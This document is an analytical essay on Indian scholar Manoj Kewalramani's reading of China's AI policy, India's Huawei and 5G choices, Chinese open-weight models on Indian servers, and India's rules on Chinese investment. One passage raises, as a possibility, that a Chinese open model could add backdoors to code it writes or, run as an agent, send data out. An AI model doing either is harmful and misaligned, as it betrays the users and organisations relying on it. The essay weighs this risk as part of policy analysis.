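# Manoj Kewalramani on what China's AI policy means for India

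## China's AI plan as Kewalramani reads it, and the lessons for India

Manoj Kewalramani is an Indian scholar of Chinese politics who chairs the Geostrategy Programme at the Takshashila Institution, a public policy centre in Bengaluru. He was a journalist in India and China for over a decade before turning to research, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Manoj Kewalramani* (2024). He testified before the commission, which advises the US Congress, in 2022 and 2024. Since 2020 he has written a daily newsletter on the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The Wire China calls the newsletter a must-read for China-watchers (*Manoj Kewalramani on Reading the People's Daily Daily*). The Takshashila Institution's profile, *Manoj Kewalramani*, lists three books: *Smokeless War* (2021), on China's response to the pandemic, *China as a Rising Norm Entrepreneur*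 (2024), and *Taming the Dragon* (2026), on how India should deal with China.

Takshashila began in mid-2009 as a networked think tank that worked largely online. It is non-partisan and non-profit, and besides doing research it runs courses for officials, civic leaders and other citizens, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Welcome to Takshashila*.

India has practical reasons to follow Chinese technology policy. It buys much of its electronics from China, it would like to grow as fast as China did, and the two countries' armies fought on their disputed border in 2020. Kewalramani's main work on AI is *China's Quest for AI Leadership*, a 2018 Takshashila working paper. In it, he assessed whether the Chinese government could reach the AI goals it had set in 2017, and he was doubtful.

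### The 2017 AI plan and command innovation

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) in July 2017 to make China a world leader in AI innovation by 2030. Officials had been moving towards this goal for years, but Kewalramani thinks the victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 galvanised them. The State Council wanted AI to raise productivity, strengthen national security and help the state govern. It set a target for "core" AI, meaning technologies of use in any industry, to exceed RMB 150 billion by 2020 and reach RMB 1 trillion by 2030. The targets for the related industries that apply those technologies were RMB 1 trillion by 2020 and RMB 10 trillion by 2030.

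Kewalramani found much the same parts in the AI strategies other governments were drafting at the time as in China's plan. He sees the Party-state as the difference, because the Communist Party directs the state and can direct private firms. He calls its way of developing technology "command innovation", in which local officials and firms compete to meet central targets.

Provincial leaders compete over AI to advance their careers. A State Council plan sets out what Beijing wants. Xi Jinping has made "political integrity" the foremost criterion for selecting officials, and has told local Party organisations that their fundamental task is to carry out the centre's decisions. A provincial leader who hopes for promotion therefore has reason to announce an AI plan and to promise more than neighbouring provinces do. State funds and private investors respond to the same signals and invest after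 the announcements. Local leaders also shield their own firms from rivals in other provinces. Kewalramani concludes that the system tolerates a good deal of waste in order to achieve scale.

His best evidence is the total of the local targets for AI. By May 2018 at least 18 provinces, regions and municipalities had announced AI plans. China's Qianzhan Chanye Research Institute added up the 2020 targets for core AI in just 12 of them and got about RMB 429 billion, nearly three times the national target. The industry was still tiny in 2017. Ernst & Young put its size at RMB 15 billion, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology at 18 billion, Tsinghua University at 23.7 billion and the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank, at 34 billion. To reach the national target, the industry had to grow by about 64% a year for three years from the highest of these estimates, or about 115% a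 year from the lowest. It had to more than double every year to meet the 12 local targets, even from the highest estimate.

This shows that officials were setting targets to outdo one another. It is weaker evidence of waste, since a province can miss a target without building anything. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank that Kewalramani cites, expected local enthusiasm to speed up Chinese AI considerably but also to risk overcapacity. Kewalramani emphasizes the overcapacity. His paper mostly leaves aside whether the speed was worth that risk, a question that turned out to matter a lot.

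### What China had and what it lacked

Kewalramani judges the plan by four ingredients that any country needs for AI: technology and talent, research and rules, data, and a commercial ecosystem.

Hardware was China's weak spot in AI. The country was the world's largest market for semiconductors but made only about 16% of those it used. In 2016 it imported $227 billion of integrated circuits, more than it spent on imports of crude oil, iron ore and primary plastics combined. The government wanted China to make 40% of its own semiconductors by 2020 and 70% by 2025, partly through foreign partnerships and acquisitions, which other governments could block. In May 2018 Xi called for core technologies to be "self-developed and controllable". Kewalramani describes this as techno-nationalism, which puts national self-reliance in technology ahead of efficiency and foreign partnership. He expected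 it to bring more state support but also more friction abroad, and possibly slower and poorer results. He also expected it to deter foreign researchers, at a time when the *People's Daily* reported a shortage of over five million AI professionals.

China was stronger in research. It already published more AI papers than the United States, though in 2011–2015 it ranked only 34th in the world for citation impact, while the United States ranked third. It was catching up quickly. Chinese authors made up 23% of presenters at a leading American AI conference in 2017, up from 10% in 2012. Kewalramani accepted this trend but saw two obstacles to it. Chinese institutions rewarded researchers for hitting numerical targets, which had fed a black market in research. A new regulation also required scientists to submit data from government-funded work for review before publishing it in foreign journals.

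Kewalramani disagreed with the usual view that China had an unbeatable lead in data. That view rested on China's weak privacy protection and its some 800 million internet users, compared with an estimated 481 million in India. But training data has to be varied as well as plentiful, and he blamed a lack of variety for a racism controversy over Meitu, a Chinese app that beautifies selfies. Chinese firms could look for more varied data abroad, but foreigners were growing suspicious of their links to the government.

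In the commercial ecosystem, the Party-state acts as regulator, investor, partner and customer at once. In November 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek as national champions, each with its own field. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's investment in AI start-ups that year, more than American start-ups for the first time. Kewalramani worries that firms sure of state support have less need to perform well, and that newcomers are shut out. He cites an accusation that iFlytek used human interpreters to fake its automatic interpretation.

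He looked to industrial robots, which the government had promoted in a similar way, for a sign of where this might lead. State media reported in 2017 that China had already reached its 2020 target of 100,000 robots a year. But domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market, which had risen to 32.7% in 2016, fell to 26.8% in 2017. One year's decline is weak evidence for a forecast, but it illustrates the worry that China could meet a quantity target early while buyers still preferred foreign machines.

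Kewalramani ends with three constraints on China's AI ambitions. First, state-directed innovation favours scale over quality, and China's heavy debts would make it hard to finance AI the way it had financed heavy industry. Second, protectionism abroad and techno-nationalism at home would reinforce each other, cutting China off from technology, acquisitions and research partners. Washington's ban on the telecoms firm ZTE had just shown how damaging such a cutoff could be. Third, the Party wants innovation but also fears it. Zhang Yiming, founder of the news app Toutiao, had recently apologised publicly, which Kewalramani takes as a sign that even recommendation algorithms must follow "core socialist values".

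### Lessons for India

The working paper contains no advice for India. Takshashila addressed that subject in a separate commentary in 2018, after NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper on a national AI strategy. According to Digital Watch's *Indian government think-tank releases discussion paper on national AI strategy*, the discussion paper identified healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport as the fields where AI could meet social needs, and proposed two tiers of research centres. The Takshashila Institution's commentary, *China's big plan for AI domination is dazzling the world*, begins by noting that NITI Aayog had studied other countries' strategies, and recommends that Indian policymakers and entrepreneurs learn from China's early start. Takshashila's listing for the commentary also mentions "pitfalls". The listing names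 no author, so the commentary should not be attributed to Kewalramani.

Some lessons for India follow from the working paper, though they are inferences from Kewalramani's argument. The clearest is that the government should set targets for the use of AI rather than the size of the industry. Officials who are rewarded for an industry's size will increase its size, but a target for use, such as clinics reading scans faster, is harder to inflate. NITI Aayog's list of social needs fits that approach better than a figure in rupees would. A second lesson is that the state should stop backing national champions when they stop competing. A third is that Indians should not expect a large online population to deliver an AI industry by itself, since Kewalramani did not expect that even of China's.

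It is less clear how far the warning about local bidding applies to India. Indian chief ministers answer to voters and party leaders, and New Delhi does not promote them for meeting its targets, so they mostly lack that career incentive. But Indian states do compete for factories by offering land and subsidies, which could produce similar duplication.

Other Indians read the Chinese record more favourably than Kewalramani does. In *Beyond Planning*, a NITI Aayog discussion paper, Ghosh and Sharma (2025) credit targeted research spending under Made in China 2025 with transforming China's place in high-tech manufacturing, and urge India to adopt its own ten-year research vision. They disagree with Kewalramani more about what China gained from its spending than about whether it wasted money.

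### The 2018 forecast against 2025 and 2026

Kewalramani was right about waste. In *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, a brief from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, Kong and Li (2026) report that some Chinese data centres are already underused, and warn of overcapacity in computing hubs and AI pilots. Robotaxi operators have yet to show that they can make money. Two of Kewalramani's colleagues, Shobhankita Reddy and Pranay Kotasthane, describe similar waste in the chip industry in the Takshashila Institution's *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire*, a book chapter from November 2025. (The podcast page for *The Paradoxes in China as a Tech Power* credits them with the chapter.) More than 14,000 Chinese semiconductor companies went out of business in 2024, many of them probably latecomers drawn by government favour.

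He was also right about the outside world, and if anything too mild. American controls now cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Kong and Li find that Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend, still lag in performance and software tools. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Contact between people has also declined. Elon Musk spoke at the first World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2018, but by 2026 the American presence there had shrunk, as Kotasthane (2026) observes in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*.

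Kewalramani's prediction that waste and isolation would limit the quality of Chinese AI, and so its global competitiveness, has failed. Chinese labs lead the world in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone, in India or elsewhere, can download and run. Sebastian Raschka reported in December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot led all such models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The strongest closed models are still American, so China has not reached the 2030 goal. But it would not be this close if its AI industry had gone the way Kewalramani feared its robot makers were going.

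The argument probably went wrong in the step from "wasteful" to "uncompetitive". Reddy and Kotasthane list electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels as industries in which subsidies helped China to global leadership. Solar is also one of their examples of waste, since Chinese factories make far more panels than the world installs. China also subsidised semiconductors and commercial jets, which did much worse. So we can't tell from overcapacity whether an industry will become competitive. Kewalramani might have reached a different conclusion if he had taken solar panels as his preview. Reddy and Kotasthane treat the state's willingness to fail as one cause of China's successes, because it let officials try many things and put more money into what worked.

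Isolation also had mixed effects. Reddy and Kotasthane use political scientist Mark Taylor's idea of "creative insecurity", which holds that outside threats push governments to take innovation seriously. They see DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that built strong models with less computing power, as an example. Kewalramani had granted that self-reliance would bring more state support, but he gave little attention to the possibility that scarcity would improve the engineering.

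His other predictions are harder to judge. Political control did tighten. The regulatory campaign that began in 2020 stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and wiped billions of dollars off the value of technology firms, and venture capital funding has since halved. Yet Alibaba is now at the centre of one of China's largest communities of AI developers, and Zhang's company, ByteDance, became one of the country's technology giants. Debt has strained local governments, whose revenue fell from about 12% of GDP in 2015 to 9% in 2022. But Beijing still found money, including $47.5 billion for the third round of its semiconductor fund in 2024.

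Whether China met the RMB 150 billion target, which Kewalramani called "a rather tall order", depends on what one counts as AI. Estimates for 2017 already differed by more than a factor of two. Counts of Chinese AI firms ranged from 1,011 to about 4,040, partly because of fuzzy definitions, according to Kewalramani. The State Council has since moved towards targets for AI use. Kong and Li report that its AI+ Guideline of August 2025 calls for AI devices and agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials may learn to inflate those figures too.

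### Reddy and Kotasthane's verdict, and their advice to India

Reddy and Kotasthane wrote after DeepSeek's success and were still nearly as pessimistic as Kewalramani, though over a longer horizon. They argue that China will keep producing breakthroughs this decade but cannot sustain them, because the conditions behind its rise have weakened: friendly foreign markets, imported know-how, confident private firms and solvent local governments. They call the recent advances "embers of a dying fire rather than a juggernaut" and expect the gap with the United States to widen. Events up to late 2026 cannot refute a forecast that long. The computing gap is consistent with it, but the progress of Chinese models is not obviously so.

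Reddy and Kotasthane follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, decides national power and that China is bad at it. In the 2020 Global Innovation Index, China's average rank was 13.8 on measures of innovation capacity, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on measures of diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. A Chinese government survey of 2022 found that only 3.9% of university patents reached industrial use. Kong and Li take nearly the opposite view, calling deployment "China's strongest lane" and pointing to factories, hospitals, banks and robotaxi fleets. Ding's figures are older than the current wave of AI, but Kong and Li mostly list deployments and official targets, and pilots are weak evidence of productivity gains. The question looks open, so the embers verdict should be stated less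 confidently.

Their advice to India is to engage more with Chinese firms. They borrow the phrase "small yard, high fence" from Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser under President Biden, which means strict barriers around a few sensitive technologies and ordinary business elsewhere. India, in their view, restricts far too much. They accept the bans on TikTok and on Huawei in core telecom networks, but see no reason to keep out Chinese makers of phones, solar cells or electric cars, from whom Indian industry could learn. For each product, they ask whether it is critical to security and whether Indian firms make it well. They judge the latter by exports, because protection at home makes weak firms look better than they are.

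| | Indian firms export little | Indian firms have proved they can export |
|---|---|---|
| **Not critical to security** | Welcome Chinese investment, imports and talent (battery cells for electric vehicles, machine tools) | Balance tariffs with openness to investment |
| **Critical to security** | Seek Chinese investment through joint ventures | Keep limiting exchange with China |

The joint-venture box is the riskiest of the four because it means inviting Chinese partners into sensitive sectors where India has no supplier of its own. Reddy and Kotasthane reply in part that Chinese businesses have different incentives from the Communist Party, though they concede that these businesses are less free to act on those incentives than Indian or American ones.

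The advice for India depends less on the "embers" verdict than the chapter's structure suggests. Chinese firms want Indian customers because demand at home is weak and rich countries are raising barriers. That would be true even if Chinese AI kept improving, in which case India would have more to learn from those firms and more reason to worry about depending on them.

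## When India should rely on Chinese digital suppliers

*5G, Huawei & Geopolitics*, a June 2019 paper by Kewalramani and Anirudh Kanisetti, examines the dangers of depending on Chinese firms. India was about to choose equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, which was projected in an Indian government study to add a cumulative $1 trillion to the economy by 2035. Huawei, a Chinese company and then the world's largest supplier of telecom network equipment, wanted to supply India. The United States was pressing its partners not to buy from Huawei. The paper covers only telecom, but its reasoning can be tested on other Chinese digital products.

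### Operational and strategic risk

Kewalramani and Kanisetti distinguish two risks. One is operational risk, the danger that someone uses a supplier's equipment for spying, theft, denial of service or disruption. One of their examples is the African Union's headquarters, where Huawei was the main technology provider. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that data from computers there had gone to Chinese servers every night for five years.

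Strategic risk is the danger that choosing a supplier will tie a country to one side as the world's technology systems split. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, warned that if countries put Huawei equipment in critical systems, "we won't be able to share information with them". That threat would apply even if the equipment never leaked anything. Siding with Washington is also risky. After Canada detained Huawei's chief financial officer at the United States' request, China detained two Canadians and restricted imports of Canadian canola oil. President Trump suggested that Huawei could be a bargaining chip in trade talks, so a US partner that banned the company might anger Beijing and then find that Washington had changed its position.

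Engineers can reduce operational risk with audits and backups, but they can't do much about strategic risk. Kewalramani and Kanisetti therefore want the Cabinet Committee on Security, India's highest body for national security decisions, to have the final say on new technologies of this kind.

Ananth Krishnan gave nearly the opposite advice in *India should ignore US-China politics in making Huawei call*. Krishnan wanted India to assess realistically the benefits and drawbacks of dealing with Huawei, and the company's ties to the Chinese state, without getting distracted by geopolitics. The two positions are closer than they look, because losing American intelligence or Chinese trade is also a drawback for India to weigh.

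### The argument about Huawei

The case for letting Huawei in starts with India's lack of alternatives. India imported the overwhelming majority of its telecom equipment, and Kewalramani and Kanisetti considered it "simply unviable" for domestic makers to be ready in time for 5G. Huawei was cheap and good, and it held more of the patents essential to the 5G standard than any other company. Indian operators badly needed low prices because a price war had cut the cost of mobile data by 94% in two years and left them deep in debt.

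Part of Huawei's price advantage came from the Chinese state. Kewalramani and Kanisetti cite an estimate by the consultancy RWR Advisory Group that state-owned banks lent $9.8 billion for 32 Huawei projects between 2012 and 2018. Such a subsidy benefits the buyer as long as the buyer can switch suppliers when it ends.

The case against Huawei depends on two premises. The first is that the Party-state has power over private firms, which China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 gave a new legal basis. Huawei's opaque ownership also makes it hard for outsiders to judge its independence. The second is that India and China distrust each other. They have an unresolved border dispute, their troops faced off at Doklam in 2017, and China has close military ties with Pakistan. A country on good terms with Beijing would have less to fear from the same law, but India has to consider that China might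 disrupt its networks during a crisis.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that Huawei's Western competitors have no legal obligation to assist their governments. The same paper mentions PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies. The difference between Huawei and its competitors is one of degree, and it is greater for Nokia and Ericsson, which are Finnish and Swedish, than for an American supplier.

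Kewalramani and Kanisetti conclude that India should bar Chinese vendors from supplying, building or maintaining core and critical 5G infrastructure, but should not ban them outright. India should encourage them in non-critical sectors and consumer markets, because competition lowers prices and cheap equipment would help connect poorer regions. The government should also publish a trusted-vendor list of the countries and companies from which operators may buy sensitive equipment, so that operators know whom they can deal with and foreign firms have a standard to meet. No network should rely too heavily on one vendor, whatever its nationality. They add that access to India's large market gives New Delhi leverage over foreign firms.

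This was a middle position at the time. In *5G: Assessing India's Options On Huawei*, Anand Benegal listed the choices as a complete ban, free access, or limited and regulated use. He also reported that the government's 5G committee was split over whether to let Huawei take part even in trials.

### The line between core and non-core

The core of a mobile network identifies subscribers and routes their traffic. Most of the rest is antennas and radio equipment. Kewalramani and Kanisetti acknowledge in an appendix to their paper that 5G makes this division less clear, because local hubs near the antennas process more of the data that equipment outside the core used to only pass along.

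Governments disagreed about whether the line could be maintained. Australia effectively banned Huawei from 5G in 2018, reportedly after its signals intelligence agency ran a war game that showed how serious the threat was. France, Germany and Britain thought they could manage the risk through regulation and engineering. But Britain later banned Huawei's 5G equipment, in July 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *'Decoupling' and the Geopolitics of 5G* (2020).

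Critics can object that partial access leaves the risk in place, and this objection is stronger for disruption than for spying. Encryption can hide the content of messages from an antenna, but it can't stop the manufacturer from disabling the antenna. If Huawei supplied all the antennas in a border state, China might be able to cut off phones there without touching the core network. Kewalramani and Kanisetti propose mixing vendors and building in backups, which would confine the damage to part of the network. But backups cost money, which reduces the savings that were the main reason for buying from Huawei.

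Another of their recommendations is a better way to decide which equipment is critical. They want separate standards for national security networks, critical national infrastructure and general connectivity, and they want these networks to be able to run independently in a crisis. This approach puts more weight on what happens if equipment fails or leaks data than on where it sits in the network. The same antenna is critical at an army base but not at a shopping mall, at least if a second operator covers the mall with another vendor's equipment.

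### What India did after the 2020 border clash

Indian security agencies had long been wary of Huawei. In 2009 the Intelligence Bureau and the defence ministry advised the state-owned operator BSNL not to award contracts to Huawei or ZTE, according to a commentary from Manipal, an Indian university. Huawei allegedly hacked part of BSNL's mobile network in 2014, but it still went on to supply two of the three private operators as well as state-owned ones. As late as 2019, the government invited Huawei to discuss its 5G plans and trials despite American objections, according to a study from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, ISAS (2023).

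The border clash of June 2020 ended this openness. India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, on national security grounds. It also began requiring telecom operators to use equipment with "trusted" status. Neither Huawei nor ZTE had received that status by July 2023, which effectively shut them out of India's 5G network and its future 6G network, according to a commentary from another Singapore institute, RSIS (2023).

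The rules resemble the trusted-vendor list that Kewalramani and Kanisetti had proposed a year before the clash, though that doesn't show that officials got the idea from them. India went further than they recommended, closing off much of the market for non-critical equipment and consumer products, which they wanted to keep open to Chinese vendors. One can defend this within their argument, since it makes a supplier's access depend on how far India trusts China, and trust had collapsed. The border clash was a good reason to count more equipment as critical, but a weaker reason to ban 59 apps at once, unless each of them collected data that mattered to security.

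After excluding Huawei, India still depends on foreign suppliers, though ones it distrusts less than Huawei. RSIS notes that India had no major maker of 5G chips and was very unlikely to develop the capability for 6G by 2030.

### Chinese AI models on Indian servers

Indian companies now face a similar choice about AI. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), by Kewalramani's colleagues Pranay Kotasthane, Nitin Pai and Bharath Reddy, cites a Nikkei Asia report that Indian companies are increasingly switching to Chinese models to keep costs down. One venture investor put the savings for start-ups at "an order of magnitude".

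Kewalramani and Kanisetti's paper doesn't discuss this choice. What follows applies their tests to it, and the conclusions are not theirs.

Much depends on where the model runs. A company can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers in India or send queries over the internet to a Chinese or American company, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program use another).

| | Chinese open-weight model on Indian servers | Chinese model over the internet | American model over the internet |
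|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the queries** | The Indian operator | A company under Chinese law | A company under American law |
| **Who can stop the service** | Nobody abroad can withdraw the downloaded copy | The company or Beijing | The company or Washington |
| **Who controls changes to the model** | The Indian operator | The company | The company |
| **What India still needs from abroad** | Chips and newer models | The whole service | The whole service |

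A July 2026 Hindustan Times opinion piece, *Let's make China work for us, securely*, argues that the cheaper Chinese option might give India more sovereignty. When an Indian ministry or bank builds its work on Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query.

In June 2026 Anthropic took its latest models offline to comply with new US export controls, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*. Takshashila researchers Amit Kumar and Satya Sahu write in *Where Are They Now* that the US directive suspended foreign access to the most advanced model overnight. This weakens the contrast between American and Chinese suppliers that the argument about Huawei relied on, because Washington too can compel a company to act against its foreign customers. The main difference is therefore that India has better relations with the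 United States than with China.

Nobody can cut off an Indian company's access to a model it has already downloaded. This is an advantage for a hospital that fears losing its software overnight. But Anthropic, which sells closed models, counts it among the dangers of open weights, because nobody can recall a harmful model or easily monitor its use.

Spying is also less of a worry with a downloaded model than with Huawei's equipment. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Simon Willison's (2025) post on *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, points out that weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators. But if a company runs the model as an agent with access to the internet and internal files, it could send data out, so the company has to control what the model can reach.

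Hidden flaws are harder to deal with. Chinese developers don't publish their training data, so Lambert notes that outsiders can't conclusively rule out that a model would add backdoors to the code it writes. He raises this only as a possibility. American closed models have the same problem, and their customers don't even have a fixed copy to test, but India has more reason to worry about a Chinese developer's intentions. A model's decisions can also reflect its makers' values. The Hindustan Times' September 2026 editorial *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* points out that systems that will decide on loans, diagnoses and welfare depend as much on the principles they encode as on the computers they run on.

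India depends on imported computing power as well as imported models, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026). If Washington restricted chip exports to India, existing servers in India would keep working, but Indian companies would struggle to add more. The best open models also need a lot of computing power. Scientific American reported that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity.

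An Indian start-up that can't afford such servers might rent them from a Chinese cloud company, which would put its data back under Chinese law. Chinmayi Sharma warns of this kind of dependence in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). She compares China's release of free models to Huawei's telecom strategy, arguing that China gives the weights away and sells the products and services built around them.

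### Whether China will keep giving models away

A downloaded Chinese model keeps working, but it falls behind newer models within months. India still depends on China mostly for the next model, and therefore on China's reasons for releasing it.

Kotasthane and colleagues give five reasons why Chinese labs release open models. The labs train models cheaply, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Open models bring China prestige, and they undercut American companies that charge for access. State-directed finance can absorb the losses. Free models also create demand for things China sells, such as cloud services and energy equipment. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, in significant part because developers build on its free Qwen models.

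Some analysts add that Chinese labs lack the chips to serve foreign users themselves. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Sunny Cheung and Shijie Wang see open weights partly as a way to offset a shortage of computing power. Kotasthane and colleagues think the shortage is a secondary reason at most, because Alibaba has the most computing power in China and also releases the most open models. That is good evidence about Alibaba, but Moonshot's trouble with Kimi K3 suggests that scarcity matters more for smaller labs.

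Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to restrict model releases gradually, most likely from late 2028, once three conditions are met. The industry must shrink to perhaps five to eight large firms that Beijing can coordinate, foreign customers must depend on Chinese cloud services, and further free releases must no longer hurt American companies much because labs elsewhere are already keeping prices down. Kotasthane and colleagues compare models with solar panels. China dominates that market but never restricted exports, because doing so would have let other producers take it over. But a solar panel works for decades without its maker's help, while AI users want updates and support. This gives China more leverage over AI customers, but also gives them more reason to leave if China uses that leverage.

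On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, Reuters reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps, or technology already public through open-source releases. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, while public consultation on the rules ran until 15 November. The proposal resembles a scenario in Kotasthane and colleagues' paper in which deploying the most capable models abroad requires a licence, but it came about two years earlier than they expected.

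The proposal is awkward for India because Beijing would supervise the transfers that let Indians run a model themselves, but not the services that send Indian data to China.

So far Beijing has not stopped Chinese labs from releasing open models abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state media-affiliated account that DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Catherine Thorbecke concluded in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off access, but wasn't doing so. The Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists articles by Kewalramani's colleagues whose headlines take similar positions. Bharath Reddy's article in The Indian Express on 20 October called the order "a switch, not a wall". Arindam Goswami wrote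 a week later that "You cannot embargo a download", and in November advised readers to watch the registration requirement rather than the list of technologies.

If Beijing did use the switch, the damage would depend on how quickly other labs filled the gap. Kotasthane and colleagues think China would gain little if that took a few months, but would have real bargaining power if it took 12 to 18 months. They advise India to keep access to both American and Chinese models, and to build its own strength in applications, data, specialised fine-tuning and the design of chips that run models on local devices.

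Kewalramani and Kanisetti's recommendations carry over to AI fairly well, with some changes. A trusted-vendor list could name particular versions of models rather than companies, because a downloaded model is a fixed file that Indian testers can examine once and everyone can then use. To avoid relying on one vendor, India would need to keep a non-Chinese open model ready as a replacement, even if it is somewhat worse. The Cabinet Committee on Security could decide which uses are too sensitive for Chinese models, such as writing software for the power grid or handling military plans, though it can't review every start-up's download. Outlook India reported that India joined a US-led declaration on secure AI supply chains in November 2026, so the committee would also have to judge how Washington might react.

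By these tests, India faces little risk when a company runs a Chinese model on its own servers to give farmers crop advice. A ministry should not send citizens' files to a Chinese API, because that creates much the same risk as Huawei equipment in the core network. An American API is safer as long as relations with Washington stay good, but the ministry would need its own model to fall back on.

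## Chinese investment and the technology competition between India and China

India can also get Chinese technology by letting Chinese companies invest. A battery maker that opens a plant in India brings machines, engineers and working methods that ordinary customers don't get access to. India made such investment difficult in 2020 and somewhat easier in March 2026. Kewalramani analysed the easing in a July 2026 article for the East Asia Forum, which he reprinted in his newsletter under the title *What's Changed in India's Approach to Chinese Investment & What's Not*. The article is about manufacturing and doesn't discuss AI.

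### The 2020 investment rule and the March 2026 change

In April 2020 the Indian government issued Press Note 3, which required government approval for any investment from a country that shares a land border with India, including money that came through a fund in another country. Its stated aim was to stop opportunistic takeovers during the pandemic. Kewalramani traces the rule to reports that China's central bank had come to own more than 1% of HDFC, a large Indian mortgage lender.

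The rule came before the border crisis, which began in May. In June a clash in the Galwan Valley killed 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers, according to Outlook Business' *India Amends Press Note 3, Allows FDIs to Select Sectors*. The rule then became part of India's wider pushback against China, and several Chinese plans stalled, including a 2023 proposal to invest $1 billion in an electric vehicle venture.

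The Cabinet made two changes on 10 March 2026, according to the official statement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves changes in guidelines on investments from countries sharing land border*. Foreign investors can now invest without prior approval if owners from bordering countries hold a non-controlling stake of no more than 10% in them, though the Indian company receiving the money must report the details. The government also promised to decide within 60 days on proposals to manufacture capital goods, electronic components and the polysilicon, ingots and wafers used in solar cells. This deadline applies only if the Indian company stays under majority Indian ownership and control.

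The 10% limit applies to the Chinese share of the investor, not of the Indian company. A Singapore fund that is 8% Chinese-owned can buy into an Indian start-up without approval, while a company registered in Shenzhen needs approval to buy even 1% of it. The industry department's order, DPIIT's *Press Note No. 2 (2026 Series)* (2026), also adds up all holdings from bordering countries, so two Chinese partners with 6% each would put a fund over the limit.

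Kewalramani concludes that the government wanted to unblock global capital rather than open up to China. The 2020 rule drew no clear line between Chinese control and a passive minority stake, so it also applied to funds based in Singapore, Mauritius and the United States. It set no deadline for decisions. Large asset managers such as BlackRock and Carlyle lobbied to change the rule.

The Cabinet's statement supports this reading, since it lists attracting more money from global funds as an aim. The first results also support it, but only weakly. By August 2026 investors had reported 29 investments worth about Rs 49 billion under the 10% provision, according to The New Indian Express' *10 per cent Chinese stake rule yields result* (2026). The investments came from places such as Mauritius, the United States, Japan and Singapore, in sectors including AI and data centres. But the provision excludes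 companies registered in China, so none could have appeared on the list. The list also doesn't show how many of these investors would have waited for approval and invested anyway without the provision.

### Why Kewalramani doesn't see a reset

India and China have been easing restrictions since October 2024. Direct flights have resumed, India issues more business visas, and New Delhi has let four power equipment makers with Chinese ownership or links bid for government projects. Kewalramani thinks the two governments are trying to stop relations from getting worse. They still have competing regional interests and distrust each other, China is much more powerful, and Beijing sees India largely through its rivalry with the United States. New Delhi wants limited re-engagement, which would help the economy and widen its strategic autonomy (its freedom to act independently of any great power).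 The Chinese chamber of commerce in India was unimpressed by the March change, calling it a "partial optimization".

Since July India has gone a little further. Xi visited in September 2026 for the first time since 2019. Officials then said they would consider production subsidies for car-industry ventures with Chinese investment, though only for existing applications, according to *Govt set to consider auto PLI applications with Chinese investment* (2026). By November ministries were urging Indian companies to talk to Chinese investors in critical minerals, pharmaceuticals and electronics, as Dey (2026) reported in *Govt pushes industries to deepen business ties with China*. These steps suggest that India wants particular Chinese technologies more than Kewalramani's emphasis on global funds implies, but they don't remove the sources of distrust he lists.

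He expects Chinese capital to stay limited for three reasons. One is that Chinese investors would probably want a treaty protecting their investments before they commit large sums, because Chinese companies in India faced closer scrutiny and legal action after 2020. India is unlikely to sign one, because it wants Chinese factories and a treaty would cover far more sectors than manufacturing.

Another reason is that Beijing seems reluctant to let manufacturing capacity leave. Kewalramani writes that China is building a system to keep dominating supply chains and regulate investment abroad, and that it has already restricted flows of capital, talent and equipment to India. He gives no examples in the article. IMPRI's *The Tariff Pivot* mentions Chinese curbs on exports of fertilisers, rare earths, magnets and tunnel-boring machines, which Beijing eased before Modi visited China in August 2025.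 Indian companies have also had trouble getting Chinese visas, according to Dey.

Chinese scholars disagree about whether such restrictions are wise. In an October 2024 paper, *Contours of a New Modus Vivendi with China*, Kewalramani cites two scholars at the same Beijing think tank. Hu Shisheng wants China to restrict transfers of industry to India to avoid helping India develop at China's expense. Wang Shida thinks Indian factories will need Chinese parts and materials, which would make India more dependent on China. If Wang is right, Beijing has a reason to let assembly plants go to India while keeping component makers in China.

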